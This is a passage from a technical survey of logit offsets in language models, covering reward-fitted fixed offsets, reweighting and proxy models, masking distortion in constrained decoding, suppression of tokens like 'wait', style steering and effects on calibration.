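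$$\hat\delta_y = \log(\alpha + \hat Z_y) - \text{the average of this logarithm over the vocabulary}.$$

The smoothing constant $\alpha$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero for tokens that never appear in the sample. Cohen and colleagues choose its value by performance on validation problems.

For accuracy, the reward is 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. This makes $e^{r/\tau}$ equal to 1 or 0 for any $\tau$, so $\hat Z_y$ estimates the chance of a correct answer after inserting the token. The bound does not cover these experiments because it requires rewards in a finite range.

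The estimate is correct on average but unreliable for rare tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million at every position, and inserting it leaves a 30% chance of a correct answer, so the true value is 0.3. The token has only a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000 positions, so the estimate is almost always 0. If the token appears once, in a correct answer, the estimate is 100.

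Smoothing only partly fixes this. With the value Cohen and colleagues used for maths problems, $\alpha = 0.052$, the rare token's odds relative to a common token whose estimate is correctly 0.3 would fall by a factor of about 7 in the first case and rise by a factor of about 280 in the second. They acknowledge that some of the tokens their method promoted were artefacts of this kind, though these were often harmless because the model gives them almost no probability in mathematical text.

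When the exact condition fails, the logarithm of the average of $Z(s,y)$ may not be the best fixed offset, even with more data, because the average gives equal weight to positions where the model would often write the token and positions where it almost never would.

### Results on accuracy and length

Cohen and colleagues fitted offsets to improve accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they sampled 64 answers to each training problem and 128 positions from each answer. Accuracy on 5,000 test problems rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, with 95% intervals of about ±1.3 points. The intervals don't overlap, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

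On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%. The test had only 45 questions, so this is a rise from 10 correct answers to 13, and each percentage has an interval of 13 points either way. For comparison, fine-tuning the model through reinforcement learning with LoRA, which trained about 10 million added parameters, reached 31.1%, or 14 correct answers. These results are too close to rank the methods on GPQA.

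They also fitted offsets to shorten answers to MATH problems. The reward was $\ln(T/\text{length})$, where $T$ is the maximum length. With the value of $\tau$ chosen for Llama, 0.7, an answer half as long counts 2.7 times as much in the estimate. This reward ignores correctness, so they kept only settings that preserved accuracy on validation problems. The table gives mean lengths in tokens, with 95% intervals:

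| Model | Original | Fixed offsets | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 316 ± 5 | 299 ± 6 | 5.5 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941 ± 7 | 864 ± 9 | 466 ± 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 ± 2 | 1,018 ± 2 | 276 ± 6 |

The offsets shortened Llama's answers by 8% and Gemma's by 5%, and had almost no effect on Qwen's. Fine-tuning cut Llama's answers by half and Qwen's by nearly three quarters, and reduced Gemma's to little more than the bare answer.

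The test software cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and most of Qwen's answers must have run close to that limit. If the offsets shortened an answer from 3,000 tokens to 2,000, the measured length would not change. But fine-tuning, unlike the offsets, brought Qwen's answers well below the limit.

All of these tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, whereas the bound assumes random sampling.

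### What the offsets promoted and suppressed

Cohen and colleagues interpreted the offsets by measuring how much they changed each token's log-probability at the positions where the adjusted model wrote that token. In the accuracy experiment, the adjusted model used 5,739 different tokens. The offsets made 137 of them more likely on average and 5,602 less likely.

The suppressed tokens became less likely because the software raised the logits of other tokens. Negative offsets contributed almost nothing, since the lowest offset in the accuracy list was −0.00025 after centring.

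The promoted tokens included " Answer", " Final", several digits and the end-of-text token. They also included " Problem", which the test software treated as a signal to stop. Without that rule, raising the logit of " Problem" could make the model start a new exercise instead of ending its answer. The suppressed tokens included " Question", " Explanation" and " Lesson", connecting words like " Moreover", and names such as " Alice".

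Cohen and colleagues conclude that the offsets kept the model from drifting off the problem. The original model often continued past its answer into text resembling the rest of a web page, such as another question or a forum signature. The offsets made this less likely but could not add any mathematical ability. The prompts used a plain "Problem: ... Answer: ..." format, and a better prompt might have prevented some of the drift without offsets.

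The offsets for short answers promoted a single line break but suppressed a double one. They also promoted "Use" but suppressed "Using", which tends to begin a longer derivation. They strongly suppressed " Check", which could save tokens by removing useful verification. The most promoted token was "Personal", probably an artefact of the data.

### Offsets computed by a second model

A second model can compute new offsets from each prefix, which removes the main restriction on a fixed list. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, propose a version called Plugin. At each step, the original model gives token $i$ a probability $b_i$ and a small reweighting model gives it $r_i$. The software multiplies the two and rescales:

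$$p_i = \frac{b_i\,r_i}{\sum_j b_j\,r_j}.$$

Multiplying each token's probability by a weight $r_i$ and renormalising is the same as adding $\log r_i$ to its logit. The operator trains the reweighting model so that the reweighted probabilities fit examples of the desired text, and leaves the original model unchanged.

Hiranandani and colleagues justify the method with an argument about label noise, or errors in training labels. They treat the original model as if it had learned from a corrupted copy of the desired text, in which token $i$ had probability $T_{ij}$ of being replaced by token $j$. Knowing all these probabilities would make it possible to correct for the corruption, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require 10 billion of them, too many to estimate from a small dataset. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore keep only the diagonal entries $T_{ii}$ and use the reweighting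 model to predict them from the prefix.

This simplification breaks the analogy with label noise. Each row of probabilities in the table must sum to one, so if every off-diagonal entry is zero, every diagonal entry is one and there is no noise to correct. The argument is a reasonable motivation for multiplying probabilities token by token, but it doesn't prove that doing so recovers the desired text.

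They also prove that the average loss approaches the best achievable value as the number of training tokens grows. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks in general. It also applies only when the number of training tokens is large compared with the fourth power of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is $10^{20}$, ignoring constants, which is far more than the small datasets the method is meant for would contain.

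The evidence for Plugin is therefore mainly experimental. Hiranandani and colleagues tested it on four text-writing tasks with two GPT-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using a single-layer reweighting model for Llama. On CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence using given words, Plugin raised Llama's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference texts, from 0.25 to 0.50. Putting three examples in the prompt instead gave 0.31, and averaging Llama's probabilities with those of a small trained model gave 0.30. On E2E NLG, a set of restaurant descriptions, Llama scored 0.50 without Plugin and 0.52 with it.

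Three evaluators compared Plugin's text with text from a prompt containing three examples on 100 Adidas product descriptions, and judged Plugin's closer to the reference in 81% of cases. Plugin's offsets changed from word to word. At one step in a description, they raised "comfortable" and "dry" above "fit", and at a later step they raised "recycled" above "running".

Another experiment more closely resembles correcting a base rate. Hiranandani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on descriptions of infrastructure only, then tested it on prompts about people. 18% of its sentences were about people. The share rose to 71% after the team trained a reweighting model on a small set of descriptions of people.

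These experiments don't show how much of the gain came from letting the offsets vary with the prefix, because none of the comparison methods was a fixed list of offsets fitted to the same data. Plugin requires the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, while the method of Cohen and colleagues needs only those of the sampled tokens. A fixed list is also much easier to apply once fitted. Hiranandani and colleagues expect Plugin to struggle with complex reasoning, since it can't change how the original model represents a problem.

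### Offsets from the difference between two models

Context-dependent offsets can also come from comparing two models. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tuned a small model and used the difference between the tuned and original versions' predictions to adjust a larger model's predictions. Only the small model needs training, and the larger model's weights can stay private.

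Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use a similar method, called divergence decoding, to make a model behave as if it had forgotten something. They mainly use it to test investment strategies on past data. A model that remembers which companies did well after 2015 will seem better at forecasting than it is when asked to pick stocks as of 2015.

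They fine-tune one small model on material to forget and another on material to keep. The offset at each prefix $s$ is

$$\delta(s) = a\,\big(\ell_{\text{keep}}(s) - \ell_{\text{forget}}(s)\big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ and $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ are the small models' logits and $a$ sets the strength. A token that the "forget" model favours becomes less likely, and one that both small models rate equally keeps its logit.

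This adjustment reproduces the desired large model exactly if that model's logits differ from the current ones by $a$ times the difference between the small models' logits, apart from a constant at each prefix. Merchant and Levy state that recovery is otherwise not exact, so they also try a cruder version that masks the $k$ tokens on which the small models disagree most in the "forget" direction.

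On a standard benchmark for removing news articles from a model's knowledge, both versions matched or improved on earlier methods. The helpers could even be trigram models, which predict each token from counts of what followed the previous two. In a financial test, Merchant and Levy adjusted the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with two 4-billion-parameter helpers. The adjusted model recalled far fewer of the company mergers targeted for removal and scored almost as well as before on a general knowledge test. Running both helpers adds about 30% to the computation for each token.

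The main weakness is that the helpers' predictions can differ in format as well as content. If one predicts a stock's ticker symbol after "1." and the other predicts a company name, the offset at that step reflects the formatting difference and may have little to do with the information being removed. Merchant and Levy reduced the problem by fine-tuning the helpers on questions and answers generated by the larger model.

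Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*, compare a model with a briefly fine-tuned copy. They treat the difference between the two as the direction of the task and adjust the copy's logits along it at each step. The adjustment to a token depends on the token's probability multiplied by the difference between how much fine-tuning changed its log-probability and the average change.

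The paper proves that a small adjustment of this kind has the same effect, to first order, as one step of further fine-tuning. The result doesn't extend to large adjustments. In the formula as printed, a positive strength moves the output back towards the original model, although the paper describes it as moving towards the task. The strength is calculated from labelled examples, and a negative value would reverse the direction.

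The strength is a single number, so only the direction varies with the prefix. Hu and colleagues call this number globally optimal, but they compute it by making an approximation at each token and then averaging over the examples.

The method gave modest gains on top of several kinds of fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it raised the average multiple-choice score of a LoRA-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 42.9% to 47.8%. When the same model was tuned with another method, it lowered the score from 36.8% to 35.7%. On eight tests of common sense, it raised the LoRA-tuned model's average from 85.5% to 86.1%.

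These gains depended on a filter that discards the calculated adjustment for any token much less likely than the top one. Without the filter, tiny probabilities produced large, meaningless differences between the two models. A tuned Qwen2.5-7B then wrote strings of repeated characters, and its share of truthful answers fell from 55% to almost zero.

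## What repeated offsets do to whole texts

A long answer contains thousands of tokens, and the software applies a fixed offset each time it chooses one. An adjustment that works as intended at each step can still give finished texts the wrong probabilities. The simplest cases involve masks, which are offsets of minus infinity.

### A three-digit example

In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) consider a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The operator wants only strings with exactly one 1, which are 001, 010 and 100. The original model writes each of these with probability 1/8, so each should have probability 1/3 once the other five strings are ruled out.

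Masking one digit at a time gives a different result. Either first digit can lead to a valid string, so the software masks neither, and the model writes a 1 half the time. After a 1, the masks force the other two digits to be 0, so 100 has probability 1/2. If the first digit is 0, the second is free and only the third is forced, so 001 and 010 each have probability 1/4.

The error comes from the first digit, where the software masks nothing. Two of the three valid strings start with 0, so 0 should have a probability of 2/3 there. That takes an offset of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the 0. This is the ideal prefix-dependent offset for this problem, because the original model completes a valid string half the time after a 0 but only a quarter of the time after a 1.

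The error can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the valid strings are 00000 and all 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, when it should be 1/17.

Masking doesn't even guarantee a valid text when there is a length limit. A typical mask allows any token that could still lead to a valid text of some length, so a model writing JSON can keep opening brackets until it reaches the limit. Dang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens, generating four candidates in parallel. With ordinary masking, the output fit the format 95.3% of the time. Masking every token that left too few tokens for a valid ending raised this to 100%.

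### How distortion adds up

Let $\alpha(s)$ be the total probability that the original model gives to the permitted tokens after prefix $s$. Masking divides each permitted token's probability by $\alpha(s)$, so the KL divergence from the original model at that step is $\log\frac{1}{\alpha(s)}$. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the total for a whole text of $T$ tokens:

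$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\alpha(s_t)}\right].$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's distribution over texts, $q$ is the masked model's, and $s_t$ is the prefix at step $t$. In the three-digit example, the string 100 has two forced digits, each with $\alpha = 1/2$, and the other two strings have one each. The average is $1.5\ln 2 = 1.04$. The distribution that gives each valid string a probability of 1/3 has a divergence of $\ln(8/3) = 0.98$, the smallest of any distribution that produces only valid strings.

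The total divergence grows quickly when a format forces the model to write something unlikely. If the model gives an opening brace a probability of 1% because it would normally start with "The answer is", forcing the brace adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ and answer in JSON from the first token. It wrote valid JSON but gave 27, the value of $2x-1$, instead of 14. It answered correctly when it wrote an unconstrained draft first. Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. Some of this gain may come from the extra room to reason rather than from the smaller divergence.

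The total for finite offsets has the same form, since Cohen and colleagues note that the KL divergence between any two models' texts is a sum of divergences at each step, averaged over the texts that the first model writes. For an offset $\delta$ on a token that has probability $p$ before the offset and $p'$ after it, the divergence at one step is

$$\delta\,p' - \log M, \qquad M = 1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}.$$

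As $\delta$ goes to minus infinity, this divergence approaches the divergence for a mask. If the token has a probability of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the total divergence is 9.6 for an offset of −5 and 10.1 for a mask, so the two are almost equivalent.

A mask and a finite offset differ when the token is nearly certain. The divergence caused by a mask grows without limit as the token's probability $p$ approaches 1, while a finite offset adds at most $\delta^2/8$ per step, or 3.1 for an offset of −5. A finite offset also still allows the token when the model gives almost no probability to anything else. For example, an offset of −5 lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.87.

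### Reweighting texts and reweighting tokens

An operator could in principle reweight finished texts instead of tokens, using the same exponential form as the smallest change that reaches a target rate. This would multiply the probability of a text containing the unwanted token $n$ times by $e^{\delta n}$ before rescaling, so the ratio between the probabilities of two texts with the same $n$ would not change.

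Adding $\delta$ to the token's logit at every step instead multiplies the text's probability by

$$\frac{e^{\delta n}}{\prod_t M(s_t)}.$$

The denominator depends on the token's probability at every prefix, including those where the model wrote a different token. For a negative offset, $M$ is smallest where the token was most likely, so suppressing the token at each step favours texts where it was likely to appear but didn't.

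For example, suppose a model picks one of two approaches to a problem with equal probability. After approach A it writes "wait" 90% of the time and otherwise goes straight to an answer. After approach B it writes "wait" only 10% of the time. The table gives the probabilities of the two texts without "wait":

| | A without "wait" | B without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Discard every text containing "wait" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
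| Offset of −5 at each step | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Mask at each step | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Discarding texts keeps the odds at 1 to 9, but the mask makes them even. If the model usually writes "wait" after approach A because A tends to go wrong, the mask leaves many mistakes uncorrected.

In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) call the step-by-step method local normalisation and the whole-text method global normalisation. For two common sampling rules that mask all but the most likely tokens, they showed that the methods can rank two texts in opposite orders. They also showed that, for some models, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions grows at least in proportion to the maximum length. The two methods agree when the product of the $M$ values is the same for every permitted text, which happens if the token has the same probability at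 every step.

Global normalisation is rarely practical because it requires a sum over all possible texts. To ban a token completely, the operator could generate texts and throw away those that contain it. But if the token has a probability of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, only about one text in 23,000 would be kept.

Özgü and colleagues approximate the correct distribution with less computation. They train a small model to predict the chance that a text will end up valid, and add the logarithm of this prediction to each permitted token's logit. They tested the method with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas. With masking alone, the KL divergence between the correct distribution and the model's distribution averaged 0.165. It fell to 0.038 when a simple regression predicted validity from the next token and the current position in the grammar, but only to 0.129 when the regression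 used the next token alone. The next-token version amounts to a fixed list of offsets on top of the mask, and it beat plain masking on only seven of the 14 grammars.

Preserving the original model's odds doesn't necessarily produce better writing. Gareev and colleagues compared the two kinds of normalisation on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using an approximate method to sample from the global version. In most settings, the local version's text was closer to human text on a standard similarity measure. It was also longer and less repetitive.

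### How reliably an offset suppresses a token

Suppose an unwanted token has a probability of 0.01 at each step. A negative offset reduces this to $p'$, and the chance that the token appears at least once in $T$ steps is $1-(1-p')^T$:

| Offset | Probability per step | At least once in 1,000 steps | At least once in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| −5 | 0.000068 | 6.6% | 49% |
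| −10 | 0.00000046 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

An offset of −5 makes the token about 150 times rarer, but the token still has an even chance of appearing somewhere in a 10,000-token answer. Reasoning models often write answers of that length.

The calculation assumes that the token's original probability is 0.01 at every step, whatever the model has written so far. The figures in the table are upper limits if 0.01 is the highest probability the token ever has, but they can be far too low if 0.01 is only its average. Suppose the token has a probability of 0.99 at ten positions and zero at the other 990. Its average probability is about 0.01, but an offset of −5 reduces the 0.99 only to 0.40, and the token appears at least once 99.4% of the time.

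The probabilities of real words vary in this way. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tracked words that signal hesitation, such as "wait" and "but", in two reasoning models. When a model was uncertain about the next token, its top 20 candidates were two to four times as likely to include at least one of these words as when it was confident. Suppressing a word also changes the rest of the text, which in turn changes the word's later probabilities.

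### Tokens and meanings

Suppressing a token with an offset does not suppress the idea it expresses, because the model can use a synonym instead. If "wait" has a probability of 0.5 and "but" has 0.2, masking "wait" doubles the probability of "but" to 0.4, even though the logit of "but" is unchanged. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suppressed "wait" only where its probability was low, and found that other words could still introduce useful checks. That helps if the aim is to save tokens, but not if the aim is to stop the behaviour.

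Suppressing more tokens leaves fewer ways around the ban but eventually damages the writing. A ban on "catatonic", for example, can also remove every other word that starts with the token "cat". In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to remove phrases that language models overuse. They applied a logit bias of −100 to Gemma-3-12B on 1,000 story prompts and had GPT-5 grade the results. With 8,000 banned patterns, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, and the stories were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

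One alternative waits until a banned phrase is complete, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability at that position only, and samples again. At full strength, this is equivalent to an offset of −23. It removed all the banned phrases and slightly improved the writing, but made generation 69% to 96% slower. At lower strengths, a phrase can still appear if it is likely enough, which allows "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries.

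### Boosting a style with SWAI

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, use small positive offsets to control style. Their method, SWAI, scores every token by how much more common it is in texts of the desired style than in other texts, with a correction for rare tokens. At each step it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which multiplies a token's odds by 4.5. The scores are fixed, but which tokens get the offset depends on the prefix. Limiting the offset to likely tokens avoids promoting words that make no sense in context.

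The tests of SWAI used two Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. One task was to rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, and another was to rewrite requests to be polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o judged which of the three styles each text had. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, though repetitive text can also score low.

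| Task and model | Correct style, prompt only | Correct style, SWAI | Perplexity, prompt only | Perplexity, SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Reading level, 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Politeness, 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% | 18.6 | 25.9 |
| Politeness, 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% | 38.8 | 31.9 |

SWAI produced the correct style much more often in every case, and perplexity worsened only for politeness with the larger model. For that model and task, an older method that computes offsets with two trained helper models had a lower success rate (68.8%) but a much better perplexity (15.6). The prompt-only results are a weak comparison because both Llama models were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

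SWAI's success depended on the scores. Shuffling them among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 percentage points for reading level and by 25 to 36 for politeness. Using the scores for advanced text when the target was elementary text reduced accuracy on the elementary class from 91.7% to 9.5%.

On the reading-level task with the 8B model, accuracy rose from 64.7% with an offset of 1 to 84.5% with 1.5, but was lower at both 2 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the decline to larger offsets promoting words that fit the context less well. Three human judges identified the intended level of SWAI's texts 78% of the time for elementary, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced.

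None of these measures tests whether the rewritten text is accurate. One elementary sample in the paper says that rainforest doesn't exist only in Africa, then adds that there are other rainforests "in other parts of Africa".

### Banning "wait" with NoWait

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before checking a result or trying another approach. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* whether models need these words. They ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and collected the words that most often marked these checks and changes of approach, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "again".

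Their method, NoWait, finds every token in the vocabulary that contains a listed word and sets its logit to a large negative number. The researchers removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". They ran each test five times and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy before and after the ban on three sets of maths problems:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
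|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The ban shortened the reasoning every time. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. The changes on AIME are too small to interpret, since each year's set has 30 problems and a change of two points is three answers out of 150.

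Other models lost more accuracy. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, wrote 49% less on average across four tests, but its accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points, and on the hardest test it fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. The smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on the banned words to structure their reasoning.

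Models still checked their work after NoWait banned the words that usually signal checking, and their reasoning was shorter. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and substituted its answer back into the original equations, but it no longer derived the same algebra five times. Wang and colleagues describe the shorter reasoning as better organised, though they base this on a few examples and didn't measure fluency.

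### Penalties that depend on progress

A model may need to reconsider when its reasoning is going badly but not when it has nearly finished. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, vary the penalty accordingly. Their method, ReCo, uses a small separate model to read the reasoning after each line and estimate the chance of a correct final answer. If the estimate is 0.4 or less, ReCo applies no penalty to "wait" and similar words on the next line. It subtracts $\beta/2$ from their logits if the estimate is between 0.4 and 0.8, and $\beta$ if it is 0.8 or above. The paper doesn't give a value for $\beta$, so we can't calculate how strongly ReCo suppresses these words.

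ReCo also shrinks the memory of earlier text that the model keeps while writing, and stops the reasoning early when the model is confident of its answer. The table gives results for all three parts together, averaged over six sets of problems for the first two models and three for the last:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ReCo | Tokens, original | Tokens, ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.8% | 60.2% | 7,078 | 4,491 |
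| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.9% | 60.0% | 5,920 | 2,067 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 69.6% | 6,788 | 3,652 |

ReCo reduced length by 37% to 65% and more than doubled the speed, while average accuracy fell by two to three points. The loss was larger on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, where the Qwen-7B model's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 78.8%. The same model's accuracy on GPQA's science questions rose from 38.9% to 41.9%.

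When Zhu and colleagues used the penalty alone on the Llama model, it shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy on the harder problems. They didn't compare it with a constant penalty of the same average strength, so it is unclear how much varying the penalty helps. They also didn't measure fluency.

*Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) describes a related method that suppresses "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" depending on the model's certainty. On AIME 2024, the method shortened the Qwen-7B model's answers by 28.7% with no drop in accuracy.

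## What an offset does to calibration

Some operators use a model's probabilities as well as its text. They might send a case to a human whenever the probability of the model's answer is below 90%, or show the probability to the staff who handle the case. An offset makes these probabilities less accurate if it is added only to change the model's decisions, and more accurate if it matches a real change in how often each answer is correct.

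### Two meanings of the word

Calibration usually means agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, write this as

$$P(Y = y \mid f(X)) = f_y(X),$$

where $f(X)$ is the full list of probabilities that the model gives for input $X$, and $f_y(X)$ is the entry for class $y$. They point out that a useless model can satisfy this. A model that ignores its input and always gives each class its base rate is perfectly calibrated.

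People who work with prompts also use "calibration" to mean removing a model's preference for certain answer words, such as "yes", whatever the question is. Content-free calibration, which Iqbal and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues, measures this preference by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". It then divides the model's later probabilities by the ones from that input. If the model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 on "N/A", the method divides the odds of "yes" by 4 on every real question, which is a fixed offset of −1.39. The method doesn't measure how often the answers are right, so it can remove a preference for "yes" and still leave the probabilities badly calibrated in the usual sense.

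### How often a model gives an answer and how often it is right

The probability that a model will refuse can differ from the probability that a refusal is warranted. Similarly, the probability that it will give a factual answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether these last two probabilities agree on questions with known answers. They sampled many answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and similar answers make up 70% of the samples, the confidence is 70%. If the model is well calibrated, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with that confidence.

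In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any of these answer styles.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. If a model gives its top answers 70% probability on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, lowering that probability would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers the loss. They also argue, but only partly prove, that training on text removes any miscalibration that is easy to learn to correct.

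With a fixed offset $\delta$ on the "yes" logit, the slope of the average log loss with respect to $\delta$ is the average adjusted probability of "yes" minus the actual frequency of "yes". For a calibrated model this slope is zero at $\delta = 0$, and because the loss is convex in $\delta$, no other offset gives a lower loss. If the model's average probability of "yes" differs from the actual frequency, as it may for an instruction-tuned model, some non-zero offset will lower the loss.

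### The size of the distortion

Suppose a model's probability of "yes", $p$, is calibrated and the base rate has not changed. An offset changes $p$ to the same $p'$ for every question with that $p$. "Yes" is still correct for a fraction $p$ of those questions, so the adjusted probability is wrong by $p' - p$.

The largest possible error follows from the shape of the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts log-odds $z$ to a probability.

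1. The error is $\sigma(z+\delta) - \sigma(z)$. The slope of $\sigma$ at any point is the probability there times one minus that probability, so the error is largest where $p'(1-p') = p(1-p)$.

2. Since $p'$ and $p$ differ, this requires $p' = 1 - p$. The log-odds before and after the offset must then be equal and opposite, which gives $z = -\delta/2$.

3. Substituting this value gives
$$\sigma(\delta/2) - \sigma(-\delta/2) = \tanh(\delta/4).$$

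For a negative offset, the largest error has the same size and the opposite sign. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from 0. For $\delta = 1$, the largest error is 0.245, which occurs when a probability of 0.378 becomes 0.622.

A small offset $\delta$ causes an error of about $\delta\,p(1-p)$ at probability $p$, so the error is largest near even odds. With a larger positive offset, the largest error occurs at a lower probability. For an offset of 3, it is 0.64, at a probability of 0.18. An offset of $\ln 4$, which suits an operator who considers a missed refusal four times as bad as a false one, turns a probability of 1/3 into 2/3.

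ECE can miss much of this distortion because it is usually computed from only the model's top answer. Suppose half the questions have a true "yes" probability of 0.50 and half have 0.12, and the operator adds an offset of 1 to "yes". The model now answers "yes" with 73% confidence on the first group, where it is right 50% of the time, and "no" with 73% confidence on the second, where it is right 88% of the time. Both groups fall in the same bin, where the average accuracy is 69%, so ECE is only 0.04, even though the probabilities are wrong by 0.19 on average.

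Iqbal and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation with 150 classes. Multiplying each class's probability by a fixed random factor raised the ECE only from 0.010 to 0.012, but it made estimates of the new base rates less accurate.

### The same offset after a change in base rate

The result is different if the base rate has changed and the offset matches the change. Suppose a model gives calibrated probabilities of "yes" on 1,000 questions, with 600 at 0.05, 200 at 0.20, 100 at 0.50 and 100 at 0.80. "Yes" is correct for 200 of them, or 20%. An offset of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ is exactly right if the base rate rises to 50%, because the odds of "yes" go from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1. The table compares the two cases:

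| Original probability | Probability with the offset | Actual frequency, base rate still 20% | Actual frequency, base rate now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The offset introduces an average error of 0.18 if the base rate is still 20%, but removes an average error of 0.19 if label shift has raised it to 50%. The model's outputs are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the adjusted probabilities alone whether they are calibrated.

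Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate the second case with two clouds of points, one for each class. The classes start out equally common, and then one rises to 80%. The best possible classifier for the original data is perfectly calibrated there, but its probabilities no longer match the frequencies after the change. In a second experiment, they recalibrate an ordinary fitted classifier on old data. Correcting its probabilities for the new class frequencies makes it almost perfectly calibrated again, even when they estimate those frequencies from unlabelled data.

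An offset that only roughly matches the change still reduces the error. If the log-odds of the base rate have changed by $s$, the remaining error is at most $\tanh(|\delta - s|/4)$. In the example, if the operator assumes the new base rate is 50% when it is 40%, the probabilities are wrong by at most 0.10.

This limit assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated. Podkopaev and Ramdas also bound the error when they were not. The total error over all classes after the correction is at most $2\kappa$ times the total before the shift, plus a term for mistakes in the estimated frequencies. Here $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of new to old class frequency divided by the smallest such ratio. In the example $\kappa$ is 4, so the bound allows existing errors to grow eightfold. With only two classes, they grow at most about fourfold, and this happens at low probabilities. If the model gives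 0.02 where the true probability is 0.01, the corrected value is 0.075 where it should be 0.039.

### What happens to rankings

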